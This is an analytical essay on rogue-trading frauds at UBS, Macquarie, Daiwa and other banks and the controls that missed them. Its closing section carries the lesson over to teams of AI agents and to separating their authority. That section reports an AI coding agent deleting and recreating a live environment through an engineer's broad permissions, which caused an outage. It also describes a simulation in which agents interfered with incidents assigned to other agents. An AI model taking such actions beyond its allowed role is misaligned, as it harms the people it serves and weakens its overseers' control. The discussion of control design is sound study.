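In July 2008, a review by UBS's risk department found no deficiency that a rogue trader could systematically exploit for long, but it listed four weaker areas. In December 2010, the same department concluded that the bank had dealt with all four. The table compares the department's conclusions with what investigators found after the fraud.

| Weakness noted in July 2008 | UBS's conclusion in December 2010 | Situation in summer 2011 |
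|---|---|---|
| Reports of cancelled and amended trades did not reveal abnormal patterns | A new supervision system had improved detection | The system produced no such report for futures until 26 August |
| Supervisors lacked useful information | The new system had improved supervision | The ETF report went to a former supervisor |
| Control staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had solved this | Staff accepted Adoboli's explanations |
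| The ETF business might need its own review | Internal audit had recently covered the desk, so no review was necessary | Adoboli was on the ETF desk |

By December 2010 Adoboli had been hiding trades for about two years. Prosecutors said he started in October 2008 by covering a $400,000 loss with an invented profitable trade (Milmo, 2012, *'Bonus greed drove trader to lose £1.4bn'*). The independent investigators found consistent concealment from December 2008.

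Internal auditors had also found faults in the supervision system's alerts in June 2010. They graded the faults as medium risk, so the board's committees did not hear of them, and the auditors could close them by reviewing documents, without testing the repair. In July 2011 they raised a more serious problem with the same system and gave managers until the end of the year to fix it.

Installing a system or training staff is easy to document, but to find out whether a control works, someone has to try to get past it. For example, a tester could enter a harmless fake trade with a distant settlement date and see whether anyone calls the counterparty. The FSA had been satisfied with UBS's repair plans in 2008, so it had some reason to blame the bank's execution rather than the plans.

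### Warnings that went to the wrong manager

In April 2011 UBS moved the ETF desk to another division. The old supervisor had sat close to the traders in London, but the new one worked in New York. *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), by the Swiss regulator FINMA, reports that warnings kept going to the old supervisor, who acknowledged them although he was no longer responsible for the desk. The report on changed futures trades did not work until 26 August, and then the system sent it only to the traders on the desk.

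Some warnings did reach the right people. Between 23 June and 15 July the desk exceeded its risk limits four times. On one occasion Adoboli told his New York manager that he had made $6 million from a position of more than $200 million. According to FINMA, the manager congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission. The FSA said the manager had also informed his own superior. On two of the four occasions, nobody took any specific action.

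The desk's rising revenue was another warning. The desk earned $9 million in all of 2010, then $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Managers expected some growth because they had raised the desk's limits, but they did not ask why revenue grew several times faster than the limits.

After the fraud, UBS's interim chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, told staff in a memo that the bank's systems had detected unauthorised or unexplained activity but that the bank had not investigated it sufficiently. Computer Weekly's *UBS systems detected $2bn rogue trader fraud, admits CEO Sergio Ermotti* quotes the memo. His description fits the limit breaches and many reconciliation differences, but some controls gave no warning. FINMA found that the bank had failed to produce an important control report for several months without anyone noticing.

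### Operations staff who saw themselves as helpers

UBS's operations division confirmed trades, reconciled records and reported on cancelled and late trades, but its staff thought their main job was to help the traders. When two records disagreed, they asked the trader for an explanation and used it to clear the difference. Much of the information they gave managers measured how efficiently they cleared differences, not whether one desk or trader kept causing them.

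The independent investigators suggested two reasons for this attitude. Some middle-office staff hoped to become traders and may have been reluctant to annoy the people they wanted to join. Junior staff had also learned to expect many differences from the ETF desk, so one more did not seem worth reporting. One of Adoboli's one-sided trades appeared on a daily exceptions list from mid-July until he reversed it in August. A junior employee accepted his explanation, and the product controllers, who were responsible for checking his profits, never heard about it.

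The product controllers were hardly stricter. They could suspend part of a desk's profit or loss, leaving it out of the day's result while someone corrected an entry. In August 2011 Adoboli requested suspensions worth $1.6 billion. Until 18 August a junior controller accepted them without challenging him or telling a superior.

The month-end balance sheet check for July showed a difference of 209 million Swiss francs on the desk, and staff reported it to senior people in the business on 19 August. Five days later a risk committee discussed it and decided that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the difference on 31 August, and the next day, two weeks before he confessed, operations staff confirmed that the positions were flat.

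Like the control staff at Société Générale, these employees considered their job done once a discrepancy was cleared. An AI checking agent has much the same job if it is told to resolve discrepancies so that the rest of the team can finish.

### The accountant who asked for names

William Steward, an accountant in product control, began investigating in August 2011 after receiving a report of a $3.57 billion discrepancy, according to Bloomberg. Adoboli said he had taken a shortcut under time pressure instead of booking every trade. Steward later testified that the explanation "wasn't very impressive, but it made sense."

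Steward kept finding gaps in the records. By 14 September the false trades had become a new problem for Adoboli, because profits large enough to hide a $2 billion loss implied that counterparties owed UBS about $2 billion. The Local's *UBS accountant recalls rogue trade panic* reports that Steward told him UBS had a problem if the counterparties did not pay, and that the London finance controller was very concerned about the exposure. Adoboli could not name the counterparties.

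Adoboli left the office, saying he had a doctor's appointment, and about an hour later emailed Steward to admit that the ETF trades had no counterparty. He wrote that he had hoped to recover the money before an expiry date in September, so he was already running out of time. Steward's persistence still mattered because Adoboli had been making large bets to recover his losses. Shirbon reports that prosecutors put the bank's exposure at about $12 billion at its peak, and that on the day he confessed it was still around $8.75 billion, roughly 175 times the desk's overnight limit.

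In November 2012 a jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud by abuse of position but acquitted him of four counts of false accounting, although he did not dispute what he had done. In *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith*, Keith (2012) suspected that the jury was not sure Adoboli had booked the fictitious trades mainly for his own financial gain. The judge added that the acquittals did not necessarily mean the jury thought the bookings might have been honest. He sentenced Adoboli to seven years in prison and put the loss at $2.25 billion, slightly below the regulators' rounded figure.

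### What Adoboli's colleagues knew

At least one colleague knew that the desk's results were false. Adoboli kept a secret reserve of undeclared profit, which he called the "umbrella", and released money from it on bad days. John Hughes, the most senior trader on the desk, learned of it in a chat message on 20 January 2011. The *Final Notice* (2014) on Hughes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor, describes how he first felt "a bit sick" and within weeks was suggesting how to divide the day's profits between the umbrella and the official result. In April he asked for money from the umbrella to cover a loss of his own. Hughes also usually reported the desk's daily profit to the bank.

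The FCA banned Hughes from the industry and concluded that his silence had prevented UBS from identifying the unauthorised trading. He knew about the umbrella, but City AM's *Colleague of UBS rogue trader Adoboli weeps in London court* reports that he testified he had not known about the fictitious hedges, although he admitted making some unauthorised trades himself. A report about the umbrella alone would have given UBS enough reason to examine the desk's books months earlier.

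Adoboli told the jury that senior managers had known what he was doing and encouraged him to take risks, as the BBC's *Kweku Adoboli jailed for fraud over £1.4bn UBS loss* reports. This is hard to reconcile with his email to Steward, in which he explained that nobody else had been aware because he had told his team, the support staff and his manager that the trades were genuine. Hughes also believed that nobody above him knew about the umbrella. The congratulations from New York show that a manager tolerated a broken limit, but they don't show that the manager knew about billions of dollars of unhedged futures.

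### Macquarie's trades that were always due later

Klein joined Macquarie as a graduate in 2017 and traded contracts on freight, iron ore, steel and coal. In June 2020, after losses grew, his supervisors told him to reduce the risk in his freight positions and take on no new risk for two weeks. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Klein, he thought he could not sell the positions within days because too few people were trading freight. He accepted that he could have done it in weeks, but he did not want to disappoint his supervisors. He entered a fictitious trade that made the risk appear lower, expecting the deception to last a day.

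Klein recorded fictitious trades from 17 June 2020 to 23 February 2022, and Macquarie later counted 426 of them. Removing them and closing his real positions cost the bank about $57.8 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on the bank's London branch imposed a fine of £13,031,400, after a 30% discount for settling early.

At the end of each day, the operations staff compared the trades in the bank's own system with data from the exchanges, which should have exposed any fictitious trade. For the first few weeks Klein's trades showed up as mismatches, and he cancelled them when staff asked. But the comparison left out any trade with a future clearing date, and nothing else checked those trades. From late July he gave each fictitious trade a future clearing date and postponed it before it arrived. He used this method for 420 of the 426 trades.

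He had learned about the gap from the people who ran the check. On 16 June, the day before the fictitious trading began, an operations employee suggested in a chat that he could avoid differences by entering a future clearing date for trades that would reach the exchange later. This was reasonable advice for genuine trades. Two weeks earlier, the product control team had told him that it investigated backdated trades only above $50,000. The limit applied to the net effect on profit, so he could enter very large changes as long as they nearly cancelled out.

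Klein preferred to approach junior product controllers in private chats and offer an explanation before they asked for one. On 23 November 2021 he cancelled several fictitious trades and booked 23 new ones, which caused more than $50 million of backdated changes. He blamed a date error and asked the team to leave $579,000 out of the day's result, saying he had entered a wrong price. The team agreed, and its figure then matched his estimate of $272,000.

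He also gave the bank's valuation team false prices, falsifying at least 46 of the 73 brokers' quotes he supplied. The team should have obtained quotes itself or tested any that came from a trader, but some members accepted his without testing them.

### What Macquarie already knew

Moving the clearing dates left many records. From June 2020 to December 2021, Klein generated 9,269 of the 13,311 cancellations, amendments and backdated entries on his desk, or 70%. Some of these came from genuine trades, but he still stood out clearly from his colleagues.

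Supervisors received a weekly email about such changes, with a spreadsheet of thousands of lines and a short summary. Until May 2021 the summary excluded futures cleared through an exchange. After that the spreadsheet included them, but the software automatically marked them as explained, so the summary still did not highlight them. The bank thought this was safe because it believed the daily comparison with exchange data covered the same trades, but that comparison excluded Klein's trades because of their future dates. A similar gap could arise in a team of AI agents if a checking agent skips some files on the assumption that an automated test covers them.

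The FCA found that Macquarie had identified the faults in the daily comparison before Klein made his first fictitious trade. Two outside reviews, completed in December 2019 and January 2020, had criticised the bank's defences against unauthorised trading. In February 2020 the bank's internal auditors reported that supervisors received no analysis of trends in changed trades, which would have shown Klein's 70%.

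Macquarie set up "Project Papa" to make the repairs, but gave it few dedicated staff and no clear terms of reference. Internal audit did not formally examine the project until September 2021. A committee responsible for the reports on changed trades did not hold all of its required quarterly meetings. In November 2020 it provisionally approved the rules that kept Klein's trades out of the summary, although members had unanswered questions about whether the daily comparison worked.

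The FCA concluded that the bank would probably have caught Klein much earlier if it had finished the repairs. Sharecast News' *Macquarie fined £13m after junior trader posts 400 fake trades* (2024) reports the FCA's view that timely action could have greatly reduced the cost or avoided it altogether. This seems plausible, since a check on future-dated trades would have removed his main method of concealment and at least forced him to find another.

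### A limit breach that someone followed up

On 23 February 2022 Klein closed one of his fictitious trades, then reopened it the same day. While it was closed, it no longer offset his real position, and a routine risk report showed that he had exceeded a limit. Staff escalated the matter that day and met him the next, when he admitted everything and resigned. The bank finished closing his positions on 25 February. The FCA later banned him from the industry but did not fine him, because he proved that any fine would cause serious financial hardship.

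Staff had seen similar behaviour before. In May 2021 a supervisor asked Klein why he had closed a trade, reopened it the next day and given it a future date. He replied, fairly accurately, that he had cleared it from the reconciliation report. At least one operations employee also knew in November 2021 that he was giving trades future dates. The February report differed because it showed a broken limit, and this time people insisted on a meeting.

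### The same gaps and a much smaller loss

Neither bank compared trades with distant dates against any outside record. Both had reports of cancelled and amended trades that could have shown a pattern, but the reports missed the relevant trades or went to people who could not use them. Controllers at both banks also left sums out of the daily result at the trader's request. UBS believed it had completed its repairs, while Macquarie knew that its own were unfinished.

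UBS lost about 40 times as much as Macquarie. The length of the fraud cannot explain this, because most of UBS's loss arose in the last three and a half months. The size of the business explains only part of it, because UBS's business was seven times as large by a rough comparison of revenue. The FSA based its fine on 15% of a year's revenue at Adoboli's division, which implies revenue of about £283 million. Klein's wider desk had London revenue of £65.3 million over about 20 months, or about £39 million a year.

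The markets probably account for much of the rest. Adoboli traded share index futures, which a large bank can buy in enormous quantities within hours, and he increased his bets to win back his losses. Klein traded in a market so thin that he thought he needed weeks to close his positions. The FCA did not report how large his real positions became or whether he increased them.

The regulators' findings therefore do not support crediting Macquarie's smaller loss to better controls. After the fraud, the bank materially reduced the risk limits for the products Klein traded, which suggests its managers thought the old limits were too loose. Macquarie did respond better to a broken limit. It confronted Klein within a day, while UBS let four breaches pass. But by then Klein had been hiding losses for 20 months, and without figures for how those losses grew, nobody outside the bank can calculate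 how much the quick response saved.

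## Which controls caught the traders

The six frauds lasted between 20 months and about five years. The table lists the main weakness at each bank and what ended the concealment.

| Bank and year of discovery | Length of concealment | Control missing or weak | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | 2 years 7 months | One man ran trading and settlement, and nobody matched the cash sent to Singapore with positions | A clerk from London reconciled the cash |
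| Allfirst, 2002 | About 5 years | The back office did not confirm offsetting option trades with Asian banks | Back-office staff telephoned the supposed counterparties |
| National Australia Bank, 2004 | About 3 years | Traders could change entries before the morning check, and later nobody checked internal trades | Junior colleagues reported their suspicions |
| Société Générale, 2008 | At least 2½ years | Staff cleared alerts on the trader's word, and nobody reviewed cancelled trades or gross positions | Accountants questioned year-end trades, and a colleague contacted the bank the trader had named |
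| UBS, 2011 | Almost 3 years | Staff did not confirm trades with distant settlement dates, and internal trades needed only one side | An accountant kept asking who owed the bank money |
| Macquarie, 2022 | 20 months | The daily comparison with exchange data left out future-dated trades | Staff followed up a broken risk limit |

No manager at any of these banks stopped the fraud by refusing to approve a trade or a month's results.

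### What ended the concealment

Checking directly with an outside party exposed the traders fastest. Rusnak stopped coming to work within days of Allfirst's first calls to Asia, and Kerviel confessed the same weekend that a colleague contacted the bank he had named. Both traders had already forged documents in other banks' names, and direct contact bypassed the forgeries. SIMEX wrote to Barings and Eurex wrote to Société Générale, but the banks relied on the traders for the answers. Outside checks also depend on the outsider being honest, and at NAB, investigators suspected that some of the parties supplying independent rates were colluding with the traders.

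Kerviel could not alter the copy of the December trades held by Société Générale's accountants, who had to use it to calculate the bank's capital. Barings had the margin file on Leeson's trades, but nobody there analysed it. A record that the trader cannot alter is much more useful when someone's ordinary work depends on it.

Cash exposed Leeson and put pressure on Adoboli, who could not say which counterparties owed UBS his fictitious profits. Cash was a weaker signal at Allfirst, where Rusnak's main accounts settled only once a month, and at Société Générale, which paid margin for all its traders together.

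Tony Railton at Barings and William Steward at UBS worked outside the trader's desk and did not depend on the trader for their jobs. Most of the staff who closed the alerts about Kerviel were also independent in this way, so independence was not enough. Railton and Steward kept asking until the figures made sense or the trader ran out of answers. Macquarie's staff did much the same when they insisted on meeting Klein.

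NAB was the only case in which colleagues' reports ended the fraud, although floor traders in Singapore and John Hughes at UBS also knew enough to raise the alarm.

Klein and Kerviel each triggered the final inquiry into their trading while maintaining the deception. Klein closed and reopened a trade, and Kerviel moved eight fictitious trades to a new counterparty. False positions need regular attention, so a bank can make them easier to detect by requiring the trader to take time off.

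### Daiwa and the case for required leave

Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, ran a fraud for eleven years. According to Time's *A Blown Billion*, he had spent eight years on the paperwork for government-bond trades before Daiwa made him a trader in 1984. The office was small, so he continued to keep the books. He soon lost an estimated $200,000, and covered this and later losses by selling bonds that belonged to Daiwa or its customers.

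According to the Federal Reserve's charges against the bank (1995), he could do this because he also ran the custody department, which held the bonds. Iguchi could therefore raise cash by selling other people's property, whereas Leeson had to ask London for it. Daiwa kept securities in an account at another bank, Bankers Trust, whose monthly statements would have shown that securities were disappearing. Hellier reports that, according to the FBI, the statements came to Iguchi first and he replaced them with forgeries on Bankers Trust stationery.

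The Federal Reserve and New York State's banking regulator criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again a year later. Iguchi and other officials then led the regulators to believe that he no longer ran both trading and custody. The Federal Reserve came to believe that the reporting lines had never changed. But Time reports that Daiwa did split the work in 1993 and that Iguchi told the bank's president this had made his losses harder to hide. Daiwa may have moved only some of the work, leaving him in control of the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995), Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, later admitted to a Senate committee that "some clues were missed". His examiners had objected to Iguchi's two roles but had not focused on the possibility that he was using them to hide the misuse of customers' funds.

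Iguchi's fraud ended because he confessed, not because a control stopped it. On 13 July 1995 he wrote to Daiwa's president and admitted losing about $1.1 billion. Daiwa told the authorities on 18 September, although the rules required a report within 30 days.

Prosecutors alleged that Iguchi made 30,000 unauthorised transactions, roughly eleven for every working day. He took few holidays, and only for several days at a time. If he had been away for two weeks when a statement from Bankers Trust arrived, his replacement would have opened it and seen the true balance.

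The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (December 1996), which is still in use, tells banks to require absences of at least two consecutive weeks for employees who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or change its books. It singles out trading staff who also have back-office duties. The stated reason is that most internal frauds "necessitate the constant presence of the offender".

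To make the absence an effective check, the guidance requires that the bank block the employee's remote access, that colleagues not carry out the employee's instructions, and that another employee do the daily work. A replacement who has to settle the trades and explain the profits will need documents that a fictitious trade does not have, whereas one who only answers the telephone may notice nothing.

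How quickly an absence exposes a fraud depends on how often the fraud needs attention. The NAB traders had to hide their losses again every day, so a single day without access might have exposed them if they had not been able to cover for one another. Rusnak's fictitious options lasted about a month, and in August 2000 he had about 30 of them. If their expiry dates were spread evenly, about 14 would have expired during any two-week absence. But a trader who knows when he is going away can choose expiry dates after his return. The Federal Reserve therefore also wants the absence to last until all pending transactions have cleared, which could take much longer than two weeks if the trades have very distant dates. A replacement would have to confirm those trades with the other party before they fall due.

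Required leave did not end any of the six frauds. Rusnak traded from his computer while on vacation, and Kerviel's manager accepted his reasons for not taking any. Leave came closest to working at Barings, where SIMEX complained in January 1995 that nobody could explain a margin shortfall while Leeson was away. The case for requiring leave therefore rests mainly on how these frauds worked. A company could apply the same idea to AI agents by temporarily reassigning their work to other agents.

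### What European supervisors asked of banks

In October 2010, almost three years after Kerviel's fraud came to light, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published its *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities*. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failures of people, processes or systems, including fraud. *Principles for the Management of Operational Risk in Market-Related Activities* (2018), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, reproduces the guidelines' 17 principles in English with slight changes.

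Several principles closely match weaknesses in the trading cases. Banks should keep strict control of the nominal value of positions, their full size before subtracting offsetting positions. Société Générale had no such control, so Kerviel's fictitious trades could hide the size of his real ones. Banks should also reconcile changes in margin with the positions on their books, which Barings failed to do for more than a year.

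The 17 principles do not explicitly mention cancelled or amended trades, but they require banks to record all positions and cash flows with a documented audit trail. This trail would preserve cancelled trades, but UBS and Macquarie both had records of changed trades and did not use them well. Someone still has to check the records for traders like Klein, who made 70% of his desk's changes.

CEBS recommended that banks tell the appropriate level of management about any event that exceeded a set tolerance or had particular features, such as signs of fraud. It also recommended paying control staff for their own performance, regardless of the results of the desk they check. At UBS, some middle-office staff hoped to become traders, which gave them a reason to please the desk that a separate bonus would not have removed.

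CEBS also wanted suitable controls when employees move between the front, middle and back offices. Leeson, Kerviel, Adoboli and Iguchi had all worked in a middle or back office before they traded and knew what the checkers looked for. But such moves are common, and nobody has counted how many traders with the same background stayed honest.

Banks and their trade associations objected to parts of the draft. CEBS set out its replies in its *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010), and several of the changes concerned controls that had failed in the trading cases:

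- The draft would have kept the front office out of confirmation. Respondents said they could not resolve problems without the business unit's help. CEBS replied that control staff must remain accountable for the process but may need to involve the business.
- Respondents said that banks often replace confirmation with other controls for trades inside a single company. CEBS changed the text to accommodate them. NAB had relied on a substitute of this kind, matching the two sides of each internal trade, until its staff stopped doing it.
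- Respondents said that they could not practically monitor positions trader by trader. CEBS removed a reference to single traders from its text on limits.
- Respondents worried that two weeks of compulsory leave might conflict with national law. CEBS allowed a "desk holiday", in which traders come to work but cannot use the front-office systems.

The desk holiday seems a sensible compromise, as long as colleagues don't enter trades on the absent trader's behalf. The concession on confirmation is riskier. Control staff need to ask traders about genuine errors, but at most of the six banks they also accepted the trader's answer as proof.

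CEBS suggested that banks test their own defences, for example by misusing passwords, creating false documents or booking false positions. Respondents warned that fictitious trades could themselves cause losses, and CEBS replied that it did not expect banks to run such tests regularly. The respondents' worry is reasonable for live trading systems, but even an occasional test could have corrected UBS's belief that it had fixed its weaknesses.

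CEBS expected national supervisors to apply the guidelines by 30 June 2011, eleven weeks before Adoboli confessed. Klein's fraud began nine years after that deadline. By then Macquarie had identified the gap he used, so another written rule would probably have made little difference.

### What a larger sample of frauds shows

Six cases are too few to rank controls. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) runs the largest regular survey of workplace fraud. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Most of the cases have little in common with rogue trading. The median loss was $104,000, and typical schemes included false invoices and stolen goods.

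Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers provided about a third. Account reconciliation uncovered only 5% of the frauds. Among 439 cases in banking and financial services, tips uncovered 40% of the frauds.

By comparison, colleagues' reports ended only one of the six trading frauds. This may be chance. If tips ended 40% of trading frauds, a group of six would include at most one such case about 23% of the time. Trading frauds may also draw fewer tips because few people can tell from a trader's screen that a trade is false, whereas a warehouse worker can see a colleague loading stolen goods into a car.

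ACFE also compared organisations with and without each of 18 controls. The table shows six of these controls.

| Control | Median loss with control | Median loss without | Median duration with control | Median duration without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
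| Job rotation or required leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Hotline for reports | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| External audit of accounts | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 15 months |

In the survey, required leave was associated with a median loss about half as large, but only 27% of the organisations had required leave or job rotation. The NAB traders knew the timetable of checks, a problem that surprise audits could plausibly address. Segregation of duties is not among the survey's 18 controls, so the survey does not test it directly.

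Losses were larger when people colluded. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that people working together can get past controls more easily. The median duration was 12 months in all three groups, so larger groups typically took more each month rather than hiding the fraud for longer. For two people, the median loss comes to $62,500 each, close to the $55,000 for one person, so much of that increase may reflect a second person taking a share. But $324,000 split three ways is $108,000 each, which suggests that larger groups had access to more money or faced fewer obstacles. The type of fraud may also matter, because corruption often involves an outside accomplice, such as a supplier paying a bribe, and had a higher median loss than theft.

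### Why these figures are only associations

Organisations that require leave differ in many other ways from those that do not. In the survey, 32% of the larger organisations had job rotation or required leave, compared with only 8% of those with fewer than 100 employees. The larger organisations were also much more likely to have internal auditors, hotlines and surprise audits. Any of these differences could explain the smaller losses, and ACFE's comparison does not separate their effects. ACFE describes the controls as "associated with" lower losses. It also encourages readers to use the figures to sell fraud prevention to managers and clients, which is a reason to be careful with the larger percentages.

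The way ACFE collects cases also leaves out many frauds. It asks each investigator for only the largest fraud they investigated in a period of less than two years, and the investigation must be complete and have identified the culprit with reasonable certainty. About 29% of the investigators had handled more than 20 cases in the previous two years, so most of their smaller cases are missing. The data also exclude frauds that nobody discovered and those that a control deterred.

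These gaps can make a control look worse or better than it is. Suppose five employees at companies without surprise audits steal $20,000, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $500,000. The median loss is $100,000. At similar companies, surprise audits deter the two smallest thefts and have no other effect. The median of the remaining three is $200,000, so the audits appear to double the typical loss even though they prevented two frauds.

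Now suppose that the audits deter nobody but uncover all five thefts, while companies without audits miss the two smallest. The median discovered theft is $100,000 with audits and $200,000 without. The audits appear to halve losses, although the employees stole the same amounts in both groups.

### What a record of failures leaves out

This problem is worse in the trading inquiries, because they usually follow only very large losses. Suppose 100 traders at different banks each enter a fictitious trade, and 95 of the banks catch it within a week by calling the supposed counterparty. Those banks dismiss the trader and lose little. At the other five, staff skip the call or let the trader answer for the counterparty, and the losses grow until they lead to public inquiries. Someone who reads only the inquiries will find that confirmation failed in every case, although it caught 95 of the 100 trades.

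If confirmation had caught only five of the 100, there would be more inquiries, but each would describe the same failure. A researcher could not tell the two situations apart without knowing how many traders tried. Measuring deterrence would also require knowing how many considered trying but decided against it, which no bank can record.

Banks' files probably contain some of the missing cases. CEBS asked banks to review their fraud cases regularly, including broken passwords and exceeded limits, and to report the more serious ones to supervisors. If supervisors published anonymous figures from these reviews, including frauds that ended within days, outsiders could begin to compare successes with failures. A bank could also introduce surprise audits at randomly chosen desks first and compare the results with those at the other desks.

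Inquiries can still show whether a particular control can catch a particular fraud. The Allfirst case comes close to a before-and-after test. The back office accepted Rusnak's paired options for more than three years, then exposed them on the first night that an employee called the Asian banks. The trader and the type of trade were the same, and the main change was the call. None of the six cases provides a comparable test of required leave.

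## Whether a team of AI agents divides authority or only copies it

Investigators at Barings had to establish who in Singapore could start, approve, settle and record a trade, and the answer was nearly always Leeson. A company can ask the same questions about a team of AI agents. Suppose one agent drafts its supplier payments and another checks them. The organisation chart might look the same whether the company has replicated authority or separated it. Under authority replication, both agents can draft and release payments, so each can pay anyone on its own. Under authority separation, several agents must act together before an action can happen, so the drafting agent could not release a payment and the checking agent could not draft one.

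### One login is one party

At Amazon, a rule requiring two people's approval failed because an AI agent was working with someone else's permissions. In December 2025, an engineer in the company's cloud business was using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Gizmodo, citing accounts given to the Financial Times, reports that Kiro ran into a problem while working on its own, deleted and recreated the environment, and caused an outage in part of mainland China. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder. Two people must normally approve Kiro's changes, but Kiro had the engineer's permissions, which were broader than those of junior staff, and could make this change without approval.

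Amazon denied that the agent was to blame. It told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that the outage affected only one service. Amazon's statement is compatible with the newspaper's account. An agent that works through an engineer's login can do whatever the login allows, so the two count as one party, regardless of how many approvals the agent would normally need. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

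A shared login also makes it hard to tell who did what. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which investigators can identify the agent at fault but not the person accountable for it, for example because the agent used an account that several people share. It recommends giving each agent a permanent identity with a named owner, and never letting an agent use shared credentials or those of the person it works for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that credentials should be limited in scope and time, and that agents should not be able to transfer them. Otherwise a drafting agent could give its key to the checking agent, which would then hold both keys. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another option, in which an intermediary program holds the credentials and the agents never do.

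The log must also record these identities separately. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, requires each entry to show who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. If an orchestrator summarizes its workers' activity as "the agent decided X", a later investigator cannot tell whether one agent did everything.

Separate logins improve the record but do not divide authority on their own. If the drafting agent and the checking agent each have a login that can both draft and release payments, the log will show which agent made an improper payment, but either agent can still make one alone.

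### A role in a prompt and a permission in the system

Developers often assign agents their roles in the prompt, the written instructions that an agent receives. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) points out that in frameworks for building agent teams, such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, an agent has no authority distinct from what its prompt describes. An agent whose prompt calls it a reviewer may therefore be able to do everything the other agents can.

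*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested how well AI agents keep to written assignments. Two agents running on the same model each had to resolve one computer security incident before a deadline. They needed the same escalation slot, but a simulation had confirmed that both could finish in time. Each agent had a written record of which incident was its own, but the software let it change both. The agents were competing, so each could gain by setting the other back.

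Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 24 and GLM-5 in 3. The other agent missed its deadline in 15 of the Claude runs and 14 of the DeepSeek runs. Kanchi then added a program that refused any action on an incident assigned to another agent. This made interference impossible, but the more useful result was that both agents finished on time in every run.

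These rates come from a simulation designed to tempt the agents, so they do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 runs of similar tests, although Opus may have suspected that it was being tested. But about 88% of their explanations for holding back mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned whose job it was. An agent that stays within its role mainly to avoid harm might overstep when that seems helpful, for instance by releasing a payment to a supplier about to run out of cash.

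Kanchi also found a simple precaution in a second simulation. Some versions of the software left the other agent's resources off the list of suggested actions, although the agents still had the tools to change them. None of the three older models interfered in 624 runs of this kind. Leaving an option off the list makes an agent less likely to use it, but only an enforced permission prevents the agent from doing so.

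### Counting who can act alone

A company can find out whether it has separated or replicated authority by listing the groups of parties that could complete each action. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, turned this into a measurement. (This is a different Jing from the one who tested the policy gate.) They start with a fixed list of outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file or reading a password. For each outcome they look for the minimal groups, meaning groups that can bring it about and would fail if any member left. The members can be people or agents. They calculate three figures from these groups:

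- System authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- The authority separation score is the smallest number of parties needed for an outcome, averaged over the outcomes that are possible.
- Principal authority measures how much one party can do. For each outcome, a party scores 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it belongs to no minimal group. The result is the average over the whole list.

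Suppose a company lists three outcomes for its payments team: paying an invoice, changing a supplier's bank account number, and deleting an entry from the payment log. The team has a drafting agent, a matching agent and a checking agent. The table shows the minimal groups under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Pay an invoice | Change an account number | Delete a log entry | Ways to act alone |
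|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, each with full permissions | Any agent | Any agent | Any agent | 9 |
| A fourth agent with full permissions added | Any agent | Any agent | Any agent | 12 |
| Divided permissions | Drafter and checker | Matcher and finance employee | Nobody | 0 |
| Divided permissions, but the checker may also draft | Checker | Matcher and finance employee | Nobody | 1 |

In the first arrangement, each of the three agents can bring about three outcomes alone, which gives nine ways for a single agent to commit fraud. Adding a second checking agent with the same permissions raises that number to twelve, while the separation score stays at 1.

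Dividing the permissions reduces system authority from 1 to 2/3, because no agent on the team can still delete log entries. The separation score rises to 2. The drafting agent's principal authority falls from 1 to 1/6, because it now contributes half of one of the three outcomes.

In the last arrangement, the checking agent can also write drafts, so that it can replace faulty ones without sending them back. It can now draft and release a payment alone, so the drafter and checker together are no longer a minimal group. The drafter's principal authority falls to 0, the checker's doubles to 1/3, and the separation score drops to 1.5. The change removes the division of authority over payments, even though every payment could still pass through both agents on an ordinary day.

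### What three coding agents can do alone

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three products that write and run software: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They compared 13 configurations against a list of 599 outcomes, including reading private files, changing access rights and deploying software. They inspected the source code of specific versions and carried out the operations in test environments. When a group succeeded, the researchers checked whether a smaller group could achieve the same result by any permitted route. The table shows nine of the 13 configurations.

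| Configuration | Possible outcomes | One party is enough | Two needed | Three needed | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 |
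| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 |
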